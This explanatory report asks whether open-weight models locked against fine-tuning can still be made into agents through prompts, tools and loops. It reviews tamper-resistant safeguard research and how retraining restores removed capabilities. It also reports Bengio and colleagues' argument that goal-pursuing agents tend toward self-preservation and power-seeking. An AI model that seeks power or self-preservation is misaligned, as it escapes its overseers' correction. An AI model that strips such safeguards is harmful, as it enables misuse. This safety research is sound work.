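# Building Agents from Frozen Models That Cannot Be Trained: Scaffolding, In-Context Learning and the Role of Post-Training

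## Frozen models, scaffolds and the question of agency

A frozen model is an AI model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, stay fixed while people use it. Most models in everyday use are frozen, though whoever holds the weights could train them further. Some researchers propose publishing models with untrainable weights (often called "non-fine-tunable" in papers), which anyone could download and run but which would improve very little with further training. One aim is to ensure that a model that works as a tool, answering questions or summarising documents, remains a tool after its release. But people can also change what a model does without training it, by writing new instructions, showing it worked examples, connecting it to other programs and calling it repeatedly on the same job. Could someone use these methods to turn an untrainable model into an autonomous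 agent?

### Weights, training and the context window

A large language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes.

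Developers train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam. Anthropic's *Glossary*, part of its Claude documentation, says that pretrained models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, and that getting the desired behaviour from them often takes a lot of skill.

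Post-training turns the base model into something most people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce outputs and reward the good ones, judging by human preference or by an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training called mid-training, which has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that trains on a more specialised mix of data, often including code, mathematics and instruction-style text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists reasoning and the handling of long inputs among its uses. The mix may include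 records of agents at work, so a model labelled a "base model" may have been trained on more than ordinary documents.

Once training ends, the model is a fixed function. Given the text so far, x, a model with weights θ computes p_θ(y | x), the probability of each possible next token y. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the same computation again. Changing x changes the probabilities, even though θ stays the same. If "Translate into French" comes before an English sentence, French words become likely. If the text describes a search engine and the format for sending it a query, a well-formed query may become likely.

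This works well because good prediction depends on context. Recipes and court judgments continue in different ways, so a network that predicts both must behave differently on different inputs. Researchers call it in-context learning when examples or information in the input change a model's behaviour without updating its weights. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes prompts, the instructions people put in the input, as the main way to program language models. It also treats each prompt as a load on the model, measured by how much the prompt affects performance on a separate task with a known answer.

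The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic likens it to working memory, though the comparison holds only while the text is in the window. A language model is stateless, as the writer Maarten Grootendorst points out in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (2026), meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. For yesterday's result to affect today's output, other software has to store it and put it back into the input.

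### What counts as an agent

That other software is the scaffold. It supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop that calls the model. Without a scaffold, a model responds to one prompt and stops. Many developers say "harness" instead. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that usage varies.

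Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses the independent completion of tasks for a user, while Anthropic's requires that the model itself direct the process and the use of tools. For the question of untrainable weights, it is enough to define an agent as a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and reacting to their results. Under this definition, a program is an agent if it has the model search for a flight, notice that the cheap one is full, try another date and make the booking, but not if it only sends the model one question and prints the reply.

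There is plenty of room between the flight booker and a system that runs a business unattended. Lassiter and Bent compare systems on five dimensions:

- interaction with an environment
- learning and adaptation
- autonomy
- goal-directed behaviour
- coherence over time

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel likewise treat generality, the range of tasks and roles an agent can handle, as a matter of degree. Many systems that companies call agents rank low on such scales. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who had deployed agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), and 68% reported that their system ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

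The scaffold accounts for some of this variation. Grootendorst observes that the same model in four open-source scaffolds makes four quite different agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent always means testing the scaffold and model together, which leaves open whether agency belongs to the model at all. The variation also means that there is no single answer to whether a frozen model can become an agent, since one might manage the flight booking but be useless for a week of unsupervised work.

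### Why some people want open models to remain tools

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that such a model's safeguards are easier to remove than those of a hosted model, and that people can run it where nobody monitors them. The report also considers agent failures riskier than those of other AI systems, because agents act on their own, which gives people less chance to intervene before harm occurs. A capable agent built on an open model combines these problems.

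In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue more broadly that the danger comes from combining agency with superhuman ability. They say an agent with almost any goal has some reason to preserve itself and gain power, and that nobody knows how to specify goals that rule this out. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. This is not a plan for open releases, and it would keep agency out through the design of the training objective rather than by locking the weights afterwards.

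Bengio and colleagues also list ways to limit an agent that somebody builds anyway: narrow its knowledge, allow it fewer actions, shorten its planning horizon, or have another AI check what it proposes to do. A company that hosts a model can impose all of these. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides what it can reach, how long it runs and whether anything checks it. Only narrow knowledge reliably remains a limit after the model is downloaded. Untrainable weights are an attempt to ensure that a model that wasn't trained to act also stays that way after download.

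If locking the weights did prevent people from building agents, it would stop those with legitimate uses as well as malicious ones. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of practitioners with deployed agents gave higher productivity as a reason for building them.

### Three kinds of frozen model

Much depends on what the developer did before freezing the weights. "Frozen model" can mean any of the following.

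| Frozen model | Training before the freeze | What a scaffold has to make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining, perhaps mid-training | No dependable habit of following instructions or of stopping when the job is done |
| Conversation model | Post-training for helpful replies | Little or no practice at long sequences of actions |
| Agent-trained model | Post-training on tasks with tools and many steps | Mainly the tools, the memory and the loop |

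Locking an agent-trained model against further training comes too late, because it has already had the training that a tool-only release is meant to prevent. Whether a lock would work for conversation models and base models is still an open question. A conversation model is easy to direct because it follows instructions, but its training rewarded good replies to a person who would then speak again. A base model has no habit of handing back the turn or following instructions. These categories can overlap, because a developer can add agent records during mid-training and still release the model as "base".

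Frozen models can perform very differently even with the same system prompts and tools. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models under these conditions on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 51.70% of attempts, while Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion, succeeded in 4.66%. Li and colleagues infer that size matters no more for agent work than factors such as tool use and post-training. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to agent training alone.

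### The comparison with closed models

Most developers who build agents on a closed model work with weights they cannot change. They send text to the provider's servers through an API and receive text back. Anthropic's API does not currently offer fine-tuning. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some models themselves, but it closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

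Developers have built agents despite this. Pan and colleagues also studied 20 deployed systems in depth between April and November 2025. Seventeen used closed models, and 14 used models off the shelf, with no supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the team. The teams avoided fine-tuning because it takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model. Two teams said the models already met their needs.

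The makers of these closed models have usually trained them to act, and customers benefit from that training. Software-writing agents such as Claude Code and Codex pair a particular model with a particular scaffold, and according to Hugging Face their makers design and optimise the two together. The API comparison therefore shows that an agent builder can do without access to the weights when someone else has done the training. It is much weaker evidence about a base model or a conversation model that nobody trained to act. API access also differs from an open release because the provider can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

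### Three measures of success

The choice of measure matters when evaluating a frozen model as an agent, because the same agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The program that picks each token usually does so partly at random, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero.

Researchers deal with this by running each task several times and reporting one or more of three figures. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. All-runs success, which papers write as pass^k, is the share solved in every one of k attempts. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of four tasks:

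| Task | Successful attempts out of three |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 0 |

Six of the twelve attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 50%. The agent solves A, B and C at least once, which makes pass@3 75%. Only A succeeds every time, so all-runs success is 25%.

When the number of recorded attempts n is larger than k, researchers average over every possible choice of k attempts. For a task with c successes, the share of choices in which every attempt succeeds is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The share in which at least one succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, cautions that all-runs success gives the probability that k fresh attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same.

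Pass@8 and all-runs success can rank two agents in opposite orders. In one *Bank-World* setting, a Gemini model and an Opus model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. The Gemini model had the higher pass@8, solving 19 tasks (76%) at least once compared with 17 (68%) for the Opus model. But the Opus model had the higher all-runs success, solving six tasks (24%) on all eight attempts, while the Gemini model solved none every time.

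Large gaps between pass@k and all-runs success are common. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores drop by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and success in all three attempts. In the business test by Li and colleagues, which gave each task 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.35% on pass@20 and 10.93% on all-runs success. If it had the same 51.7% chance of success on every task, its all-runs figure would have been about two in a million. It evidently completes some tasks nearly every time and many others only occasionally.

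Retrying lets a scaffold benefit from a frozen model's high pass@k only if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no damage. Code that fails its tests can be discarded. In the business tasks, however, many failed attempts ended normally after making valid changes to the records, and nothing in the agent's closing message indicated the failure.

The same figures help to distinguish two effects that training or a better scaffold might have. Elicitation makes the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, while expansion lets it solve tasks it had not solved in any of the attempts tried. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k does not change, this suggests elicitation. A rise in pass@k at large k suggests expansion, though only relative to the number of attempts made.

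## Weights that resist training and what they leave open

A developer who wants to publish untrainable weights has two conflicting aims. The model should work as well as it would without the protection, and further training without permission should improve it little. Either aim is easy to meet alone, since an ordinary release meets the first and overwriting the weights with random noise would meet the second.

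### Early methods restricted chosen subjects

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, introduced the term "non-fine-tunable learning". They worked with image classifiers and image generators, and wanted to stop people from adapting them to particular tasks, such as inferring sensitive personal information from photographs. Their method rehearses the misuse in advance. Software simulates somebody fine-tuning the model on the restricted task, measures how well that went, and adjusts the starting weights so that it would have gone worse. These rounds alternate with ordinary training on the model's original task. The developer in effect minimises

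−(loss on the restricted task after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (loss on the original task),

where loss is a measure of error and μ sets how much the original task matters. In their tests, adapting a protected model to a restricted task cost about as much as training a new model from scratch, and sometimes more.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar rehearsal to a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They restricted hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and in separate experiments tried to make the model's refusals of harmful requests harder to remove. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the protected one 28.1%. After 26 different attempts to retrain it, the protected model averaged 35.2%. However, the protection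 reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the protected model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary one.

Later work found the protection less durable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other safeguards on a similar Llama model and found that modest further training could restore most of the restricted biology knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left the method out of its comparisons, partly because earlier tests had shown that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests safeguards of this kind, found that defences added after pretraining mostly failed under systematic testing.

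Even a durable version of either method would be hard to use against training for agency, because both need examples of what the developer wants to forbid. Hazardous biology has its own literature, but training for agency draws on coding, web browsing, form-filling and planning, which people also want from a tool. A developer who doesn't want to list every forbidden use needs weights that resist training of any kind.

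### Private Mask Pre-Training

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step method for building such a lock into a model during pretraining.

1. **Find a subnetwork early.** The developer starts pretraining with a short warm-up of 500 steps. At each step, software ranks every weight by the size of its gradient, meaning how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the loss, and marks the top 70%. The developer keeps the first set of marks that has become stable, with at least 99% overlap between one step and the next for five steps running. This list of marked weights is the mask.
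2. **Train only that part.** For the rest of pretraining, only the marked weights change. The other 30% keep their starting values, but they still take part in every computation, so the marked weights learn to work around them.
3. **Release all the weights and keep the mask secret.** Nothing in the published file labels which weights the developer trained.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the released model changes both groups of weights. The developer can give trusted users the mask so that they train only the marked weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but only partly made up for the lock.

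The explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning goes badly is based on curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their current values. Call the trained weights a and the untouched ones b. Pretraining has moved a to where the loss is fairly flat, so small changes in a do little harm, but the model has come to depend on b keeping its exact values. Suppose the loss near the released weights rises by 0.01a² + 5b², with a and b measured from their released values. Moving a by 0.1 adds 0.0001 to the loss, while moving b by the same amount adds 0.05, or 500 times as much.

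Wang and colleagues make this argument with a second-order Taylor expansion. If L is the pretraining loss, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and η the step size, then one step of fine-tuning moves the weights by −ηg, and afterwards

L(new) ≈ L(old) − η ∇L·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where ∇L is the gradient of L and H is the matrix of its curvatures. The gradient is zero for a, because pretraining has already found the best values of a for this particular b. The last term is positive whenever the step moves b, because the loss curves upwards in those directions. Each step of fine-tuning would therefore tend to damage what the model already knows, and this damage would offset the progress on the new task.

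The proof has a gap because nobody trained b, so its gradient is generally not zero, and changing b might improve the model. That possible improvement scales with η and the damage with η², so if the new training data resembled the old, a small enough step would lower the loss, contrary to Wang and colleagues' proposition that it rises. The proposition also concerns the loss on the original pretraining text, which can rise while the model gets better at the task it is being trained for. Better support comes from their experiment moving a trained model's weights in random directions, where the loss stayed nearly flat if they moved only the marked weights and climbed steeply if they moved all of them. This makes it plausible that careless training does damage, but leaves open how much careful training could still improve the model.

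### How much training the mask prevents

They tested the method on GPT-2 and on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with TinyLlama's design. They pretrained each model with and without the lock, then fine-tuned both versions on GLUE, a collection of short language tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test sentences in MNLI's "matched" version come from the same kinds of text as the training sentences. In SST-2 the model judges whether a film review is favourable, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives TinyLlama's accuracy before and after full fine-tuning without the mask. Its last column compares the locked model's gain with the unlocked model's.

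| Task | Unlocked: released → fine-tuned | Locked: released → fine-tuned | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-matched | 36.8% → 71.2% | 32.8% → 59.5% | 78% |
| SST-2 | 50.7% → 83.1% | 50.8% → 76.0% | 78% |
| QQP | 36.8% → 86.5% | 38.7% → 78.2% | 80% |
| QNLI | 50.6% → 79.4% | 50.7% → 63.8% | 45% |

The lock weakened training without blocking it. On three of these four tasks, an unauthorised user still got about four fifths of the normal improvement. The lock did better on RTE, a small task about whether one text implies another, where the locked model ended below its released score, but the unlocked model had gained less than two points there anyway. On GPT-2, the lock's effect was clearest on SST-2, where both models started at 50.0% and fine-tuning raised the unlocked one to 79.2% and the locked one to 65.9%. Different learning rates and longer training did not close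 the gap between locked and unlocked models.

The released scores are a bigger problem. MNLI has three possible answers and SST-2 has two, so guessing would score about 33% and 50%. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, point out that when both versions score near chance, the comparison cannot show that the lock preserved the model's abilities. The model had little ability to preserve after a pretraining run of 20,000 updates on one graphics processor. Each update used 32 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 164 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their research models on 550 billion, over 3,000 times as many. It is unknown whether the mask would hold back a model good enough to be worth turning into an agent.

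The method also depends on keeping the mask secret. Wang and colleagues argue that someone who sees only the gradients could not reliably tell the two groups of weights apart, but Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that other statistics might reveal the mask. A developer who shares the mask with trusted users has to trust all of them permanently, because nobody can change the mask for copies already downloaded.

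### Newer locks and larger models

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple designed a way to lock a model against training that doesn't depend on keeping anything secret after release. It exploits the extra memory that training needs. To produce an output, a computer can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. To train, it normally has to keep them all, because it goes backwards through the layers to work out how each weight contributed to the error. The method replaces some of the model's blocks with stacks of 140 to 150 very thin layers, which have about as many weights in total as the originals and learn to produce the same outputs. The modified model needs slightly more computing resources to run and far more to train.

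They define a lock as having strength κ if reaching any given level of performance on any new task takes at least κ times as much computing time as it would with the original model. On Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, fine-tuning the locked version to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much computation as reaching the same result with the original. With ordinary, unoptimised software, it took 109 times as much computing time, which they treat as an upper bound. The locked model never reached the original's best result. Even before any fine-tuning, locking lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%.

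A sixfold price would deter hobbyists more than companies or governments. Sakamoto and colleagues also accept that no lock can stop someone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, or to train a new one to imitate the locked model's outputs.

Rosati and colleagues slow training by directly increasing the curvature of the loss, and their method is quick enough to apply to much larger models. Standard training has to take smaller steps where the loss curves more sharply, or it overshoots. If L is the maximum curvature, a safe step size is about 1/L, and even the best method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that grows with √L. Making the curvature 10,000 times greater would therefore multiply that number by about 100. Their algorithm stretches some of the model's internal transformations and adds layers that exactly undo the stretching, so the curvature rises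 but the outputs stay the same. It took under 15 seconds on ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. But they also prove that, for a broad class of such methods including their own, someone who knows enough about how the model was altered can restore fast training with computation that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

Other recent methods still restrict particular subjects. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop a model from learning forbidden material it has never seen, by weakening the paths through which it would learn. This helped on several smaller models. On the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, a measure of how much forbidden text the model could reproduce after five rounds of training reached 92.9% with the protection and 90.9% without it. The protection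 cut that figure to 45.1% when the developer had prepared with exactly the examples the attacker would use, but a developer can rarely count on that. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppresses a subject during pretraining. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unrestricted model as one whose developer had only filtered the subject out.

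*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents the defence closest to agent training, because it targets reinforcement learning, which developers use for much of that training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training favours each answer according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. If the answers are nearly identical, so are their scores, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. The defence therefore trains the model to respond to harmful requests with very little variety. Across three models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms, it reduced the harmfulness resulting from reinforcement learning by an average of 52.4%, compared with 6.4% for earlier defences.

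However, they deliberately left harmless training possible, such as teaching a model to book flights, and Li, Wang and colleagues preserved it too. Only the general locks would therefore hinder someone training a tool-like model to act, and the evidence for those locks comes from tasks such as classifying sentences and predicting text. Nobody has yet shown how well they resist training on records of agents at work.

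### Why a useful model leaves the context open

Suppose that somebody solves all of these problems and publishes a capable model that no affordable training can improve. What the model does still depends on two things, which the notation p(output | context; weights) keeps apart. Call the released weights W. A successful lock meets two conditions:

- **Usefulness:** for the inputs people ordinarily give it, p(output | context; W) is close to what the unlocked model would have produced.
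- **Resistance:** if someone puts W through any training run they can afford and gets new weights W′, then p(output | context; W′) is not much better at the new task than p(output | context; W).

The resistance condition applies only to people who change W. A scaffold changes only the context, and every call to the model uses the weights exactly as the developer released them, so the condition doesn't restrict scaffolding. Sakamoto and colleagues list portability, inspection, reuse as a starting point and fine-tuning among the things that open weights make possible, and they describe their method as constraining only fine-tuning.

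The usefulness condition then helps the agent builder. In the flight-booking example, the scaffold might prompt the model to pick the cheapest of several listed flights, then to judge whether the airline's reply means that the flight is full, then to write a new search in a given format. These are all reasonable requests to make of a tool. A developer who tried to preserve usefulness only for contexts that no agent needs would also make the model a poor tool, because it couldn't compare options, read an error message or fill in a form.

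Some locks against training preserve everything the original model could do inside a scaffold. Rosati and colleagues designed theirs to leave the model's outputs unchanged for every possible input, including an agent's instructions and the results of its searches. Other locks preserve more of the model's abilities the closer they come to leaving its outputs unchanged.

By this argument, the locked and unlocked versions should do about equally well with the same scaffold, so experiments on ordinary frozen models are good evidence about untrainable ones. Neither version will necessarily make a good agent. If the unlocked one would have lost track of the task after five steps, so will the locked one. A lock that only approximately preserves usefulness might accidentally make the model a worse agent. Sakamoto and colleagues trained their replacement layers on web text in stretches of 2,048 tokens,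 and mainly checked the result on text prediction and multiple-choice questions. An agent's context can run much longer than that, and small errors that don't matter in one answer might add up over fifty. But a developer who counted on these errors to hinder agents would be relying on a defect that users with long documents would want fixed.

### Supplying what training left out

*Deep Ignorance* directly tests whether context can make up for something missing from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and showed no apparent loss elsewhere. They stayed that way through as many as 10,000 steps of further training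 on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, which is strong resistance to training by the standards of the field.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract at hand. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the context. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the information out of the weights, but the models could still use it while the abstract was in the context.

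O'Brien and colleagues partly closed this gap by adding circuit-breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The models then did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. So a developer can restrict what a model does with its context, but only by giving up usefulness on that subject. This is a reasonable trade for a narrow area of biology, but restricting agency this way would make the model bad at reading results and choosing what to do next. Even with the combined protection, none of the models they tested withstood further training and the supplied abstracts together.

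The experiment is better evidence about facts than about skills. Answering a question from an abstract takes reading comprehension, which filtering had left intact, and the abstract contained the missing fact. A model that has never practised long tasks may lack skills that are harder to write down, such as the habit of checking whether an action worked. Worked examples in the context can supply some of these skills, but only help once the model's text can cause actions.

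## The loop and tools that turn text prediction into action

A language model only outputs text. If it writes a command to delete a file, the file remains until another program, such as a scaffold, runs the command. The scaffold then adds the result to the model's next input. Repeating this process is enough to make a simple agent.

### One cycle of the loop

Each cycle has six steps.

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
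2. The model continues this text, usually with a short piece of reasoning (the thought) and then an action, such as a search query or a command.
3. Ordinary code finds the action in the output. It may look for text between two agreed markers, or the software serving the model may return the tool's name and arguments as separate fields.
4. The scaffold runs the action.
5. It adds the thought, the action and the result (the observation) to the record.
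6. It stops if the model has submitted its work or asked for no further action, or if the run has reached a limit on steps, time or money. Otherwise it starts again at step 1.

Let q be the task together with the scaffold's instructions, and h_t the record after t cycles. Each cycle then computes

(r_t, a_t) ~ p_θ( · | q, h_{t−1}), and afterwards h_t = h_{t−1} + (r_t, a_t, o_t),

where r_t is the thought, a_t the action and o_t the observation, and "~" means "sampled from". Since θ stays fixed, the agent reacts to what it finds only because h keeps growing.

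*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design. Researchers had already prompted models to reason step by step or to choose actions, and ReAct alternated the two. It treats a thought as an action that changes nothing outside the model but stays in the context, where it can guide later actions. When answering factual questions, for example, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

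Yao and colleagues gave a frozen model, PaLM-540B, a few worked examples in its prompt. It beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site. The loop helped less on factual questions. It scored 60.9% on a fact-checking test, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without actions, but on questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages it scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4%. On those same questions, the loop did worst of the four prompting methods tested with PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters.

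*ReAct* attributed much of its success to the thoughts, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that thoughts make a model good at planning, but it does not affect the cycle of acting and observing, which current scaffolds still use.

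### A software repair from start to finish

Software repair has become the standard test of this loop. One small bug concerned `kernS`, a function in the Python mathematics library SymPy that turns text into a formula. A user reported that giving it `(2*x)/(x-1)` caused an error, because the line `hit = kern in s` used a variable called `kern` that had no value yet. An agent's run might go like this:

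| Step | What the model writes | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thought that it should reproduce the error, and a command that calls `kernS` on the user's example | Runs the command in a copy of the library and appends the error message, with its line number |
| 2 | A command to print the code around that line | Appends the printed lines, which show that `kern` gets a value only inside an `if` branch |
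| 3 | A thought that this input skips the branch, and a command that rewrites the lines so that `hit` is false in that case | Changes the file and appends a note that the command succeeded |
| 4 | A command that runs the user's example again, followed by the library's existing tests | Appends the formula that `kernS` now returns and the test results |
| 5 | A command to submit | Ends the loop and saves the difference between the old and new files |

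The code in the right-hand column contains nothing about algebra or debugging, so it would work equally well for a bug in a web server. The model produces the diagnosis and repair in five separate calls, each an ordinary tool request.

The `kernS` bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Each task is a real problem that developers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must then pass two sets of tests that it has not seen. The first set failed before the original fix, and the second passed before it and should still pass. For `kernS`, the first set checks that the user's example gives the right formula. Ninety-three software developers helped choose the tasks by screening 1,699 candidates for vague descriptions and unfair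 tests. They estimated that 196 of the final 500 would take less than 15 minutes to fix, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks, so the models had evidently seen those tasks in training. The top score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the scores it tracked rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

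### The rest of the scaffold

A scaffold can consist of little more than the loop. The research program mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines of Python and one tool, a shell that runs typed commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent's source code with that of ten larger scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. All eleven use some version of the *ReAct* loop. Much of the extra code in the larger scaffolds deals with safety, convenience and connections to other software.

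A tool definition is a short text giving the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. The model reads these definitions in its prompt, and the scaffold connects each name to a piece of code. Claude Code has 43 tools and leaves some definitions out of the prompt until the model needs them. A shell can replace most of these tools, because commands can read and edit files, run tests, install programs and fetch web pages. A shell also lets the model do a great deal of damage, so many scaffolds ask the user before running risky commands or confine them to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. Whoever runs an open scaffold can switch these protections off. Pi, an open-source scaffold, deliberately has no sandbox.

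Long jobs produce more text than the context window can hold. Scaffolds handle this by compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with shorter text. Mistral Vibe has a model summarise the conversation once it reaches a set length. SWE-agent, an earlier research scaffold from the group behind mini-SWE-agent, reduced each observation except the last five to a single line.

Planning can rely on instructions, such as telling the model to write a list of steps before it starts. Some scaffolds enforce planning with code. In Mistral Vibe's planning mode, the model can edit only the plan file, and the scaffold presents the finished plan for review before allowing other edits.

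A scaffold can also call more copies of the model, each with its own context window. Claude Code can run one copy as a coordinator that assigns research, writing and checking to other copies and combines their reports. The copies share the same weights, so using more of them adds no knowledge or skill, but no copy has to keep the details of the whole job in its context.

Scaffolds handle errors ranging from lost connections to broken commands. If a length limit cuts off the model's output, Pi runs none of the actions in it, because an incomplete command may still be valid and do the wrong thing. Aider, a scaffold for editing code, checks the model's edits for errors and failed tests, and sends any problems back to the model for up to three rounds of correction. A prompt is a weaker safeguard than code like this. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, editing a file without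 reading it first will cause an error, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks whether the file has been read.

### How much the tool interface matters

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested whether better tools alone could improve an agent. They kept GPT-4 Turbo's weights fixed and changed the commands it could use and the feedback it received. On 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench, the model solved 11.0% with an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% with the new commands and feedback.

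The interface gave the model a search command that listed matching places in the code briefly, a viewer that displayed 100 lines of a file at a time, and a command that replaced a chosen range of lines. After each edit it showed the new version. It also rejected edits that introduced basic errors such as a missing bracket. Yang and colleagues then removed or replaced one feature at a time:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
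|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No automatic check on edits | 15.0% |
| All past observations kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the entire file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |

The smallest differences may be chance, since 1.7 points is only five tasks, but the larger ones are informative. Showing search results one at a time, as many text editors do, worked worse than having no search tool, because the model tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window. Without the editing command, the model had to rewrite whole files or use shell commands that gave no feedback. Yang and colleagues found these problems by reading failed runs and trying different settings on separate practice tasks, work that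 software can now partly automate.

By 2026, a plain shell was enough for some models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving 642, and ran three open-weight models with mini-SWE-agent and with two scaffolds that have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
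| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

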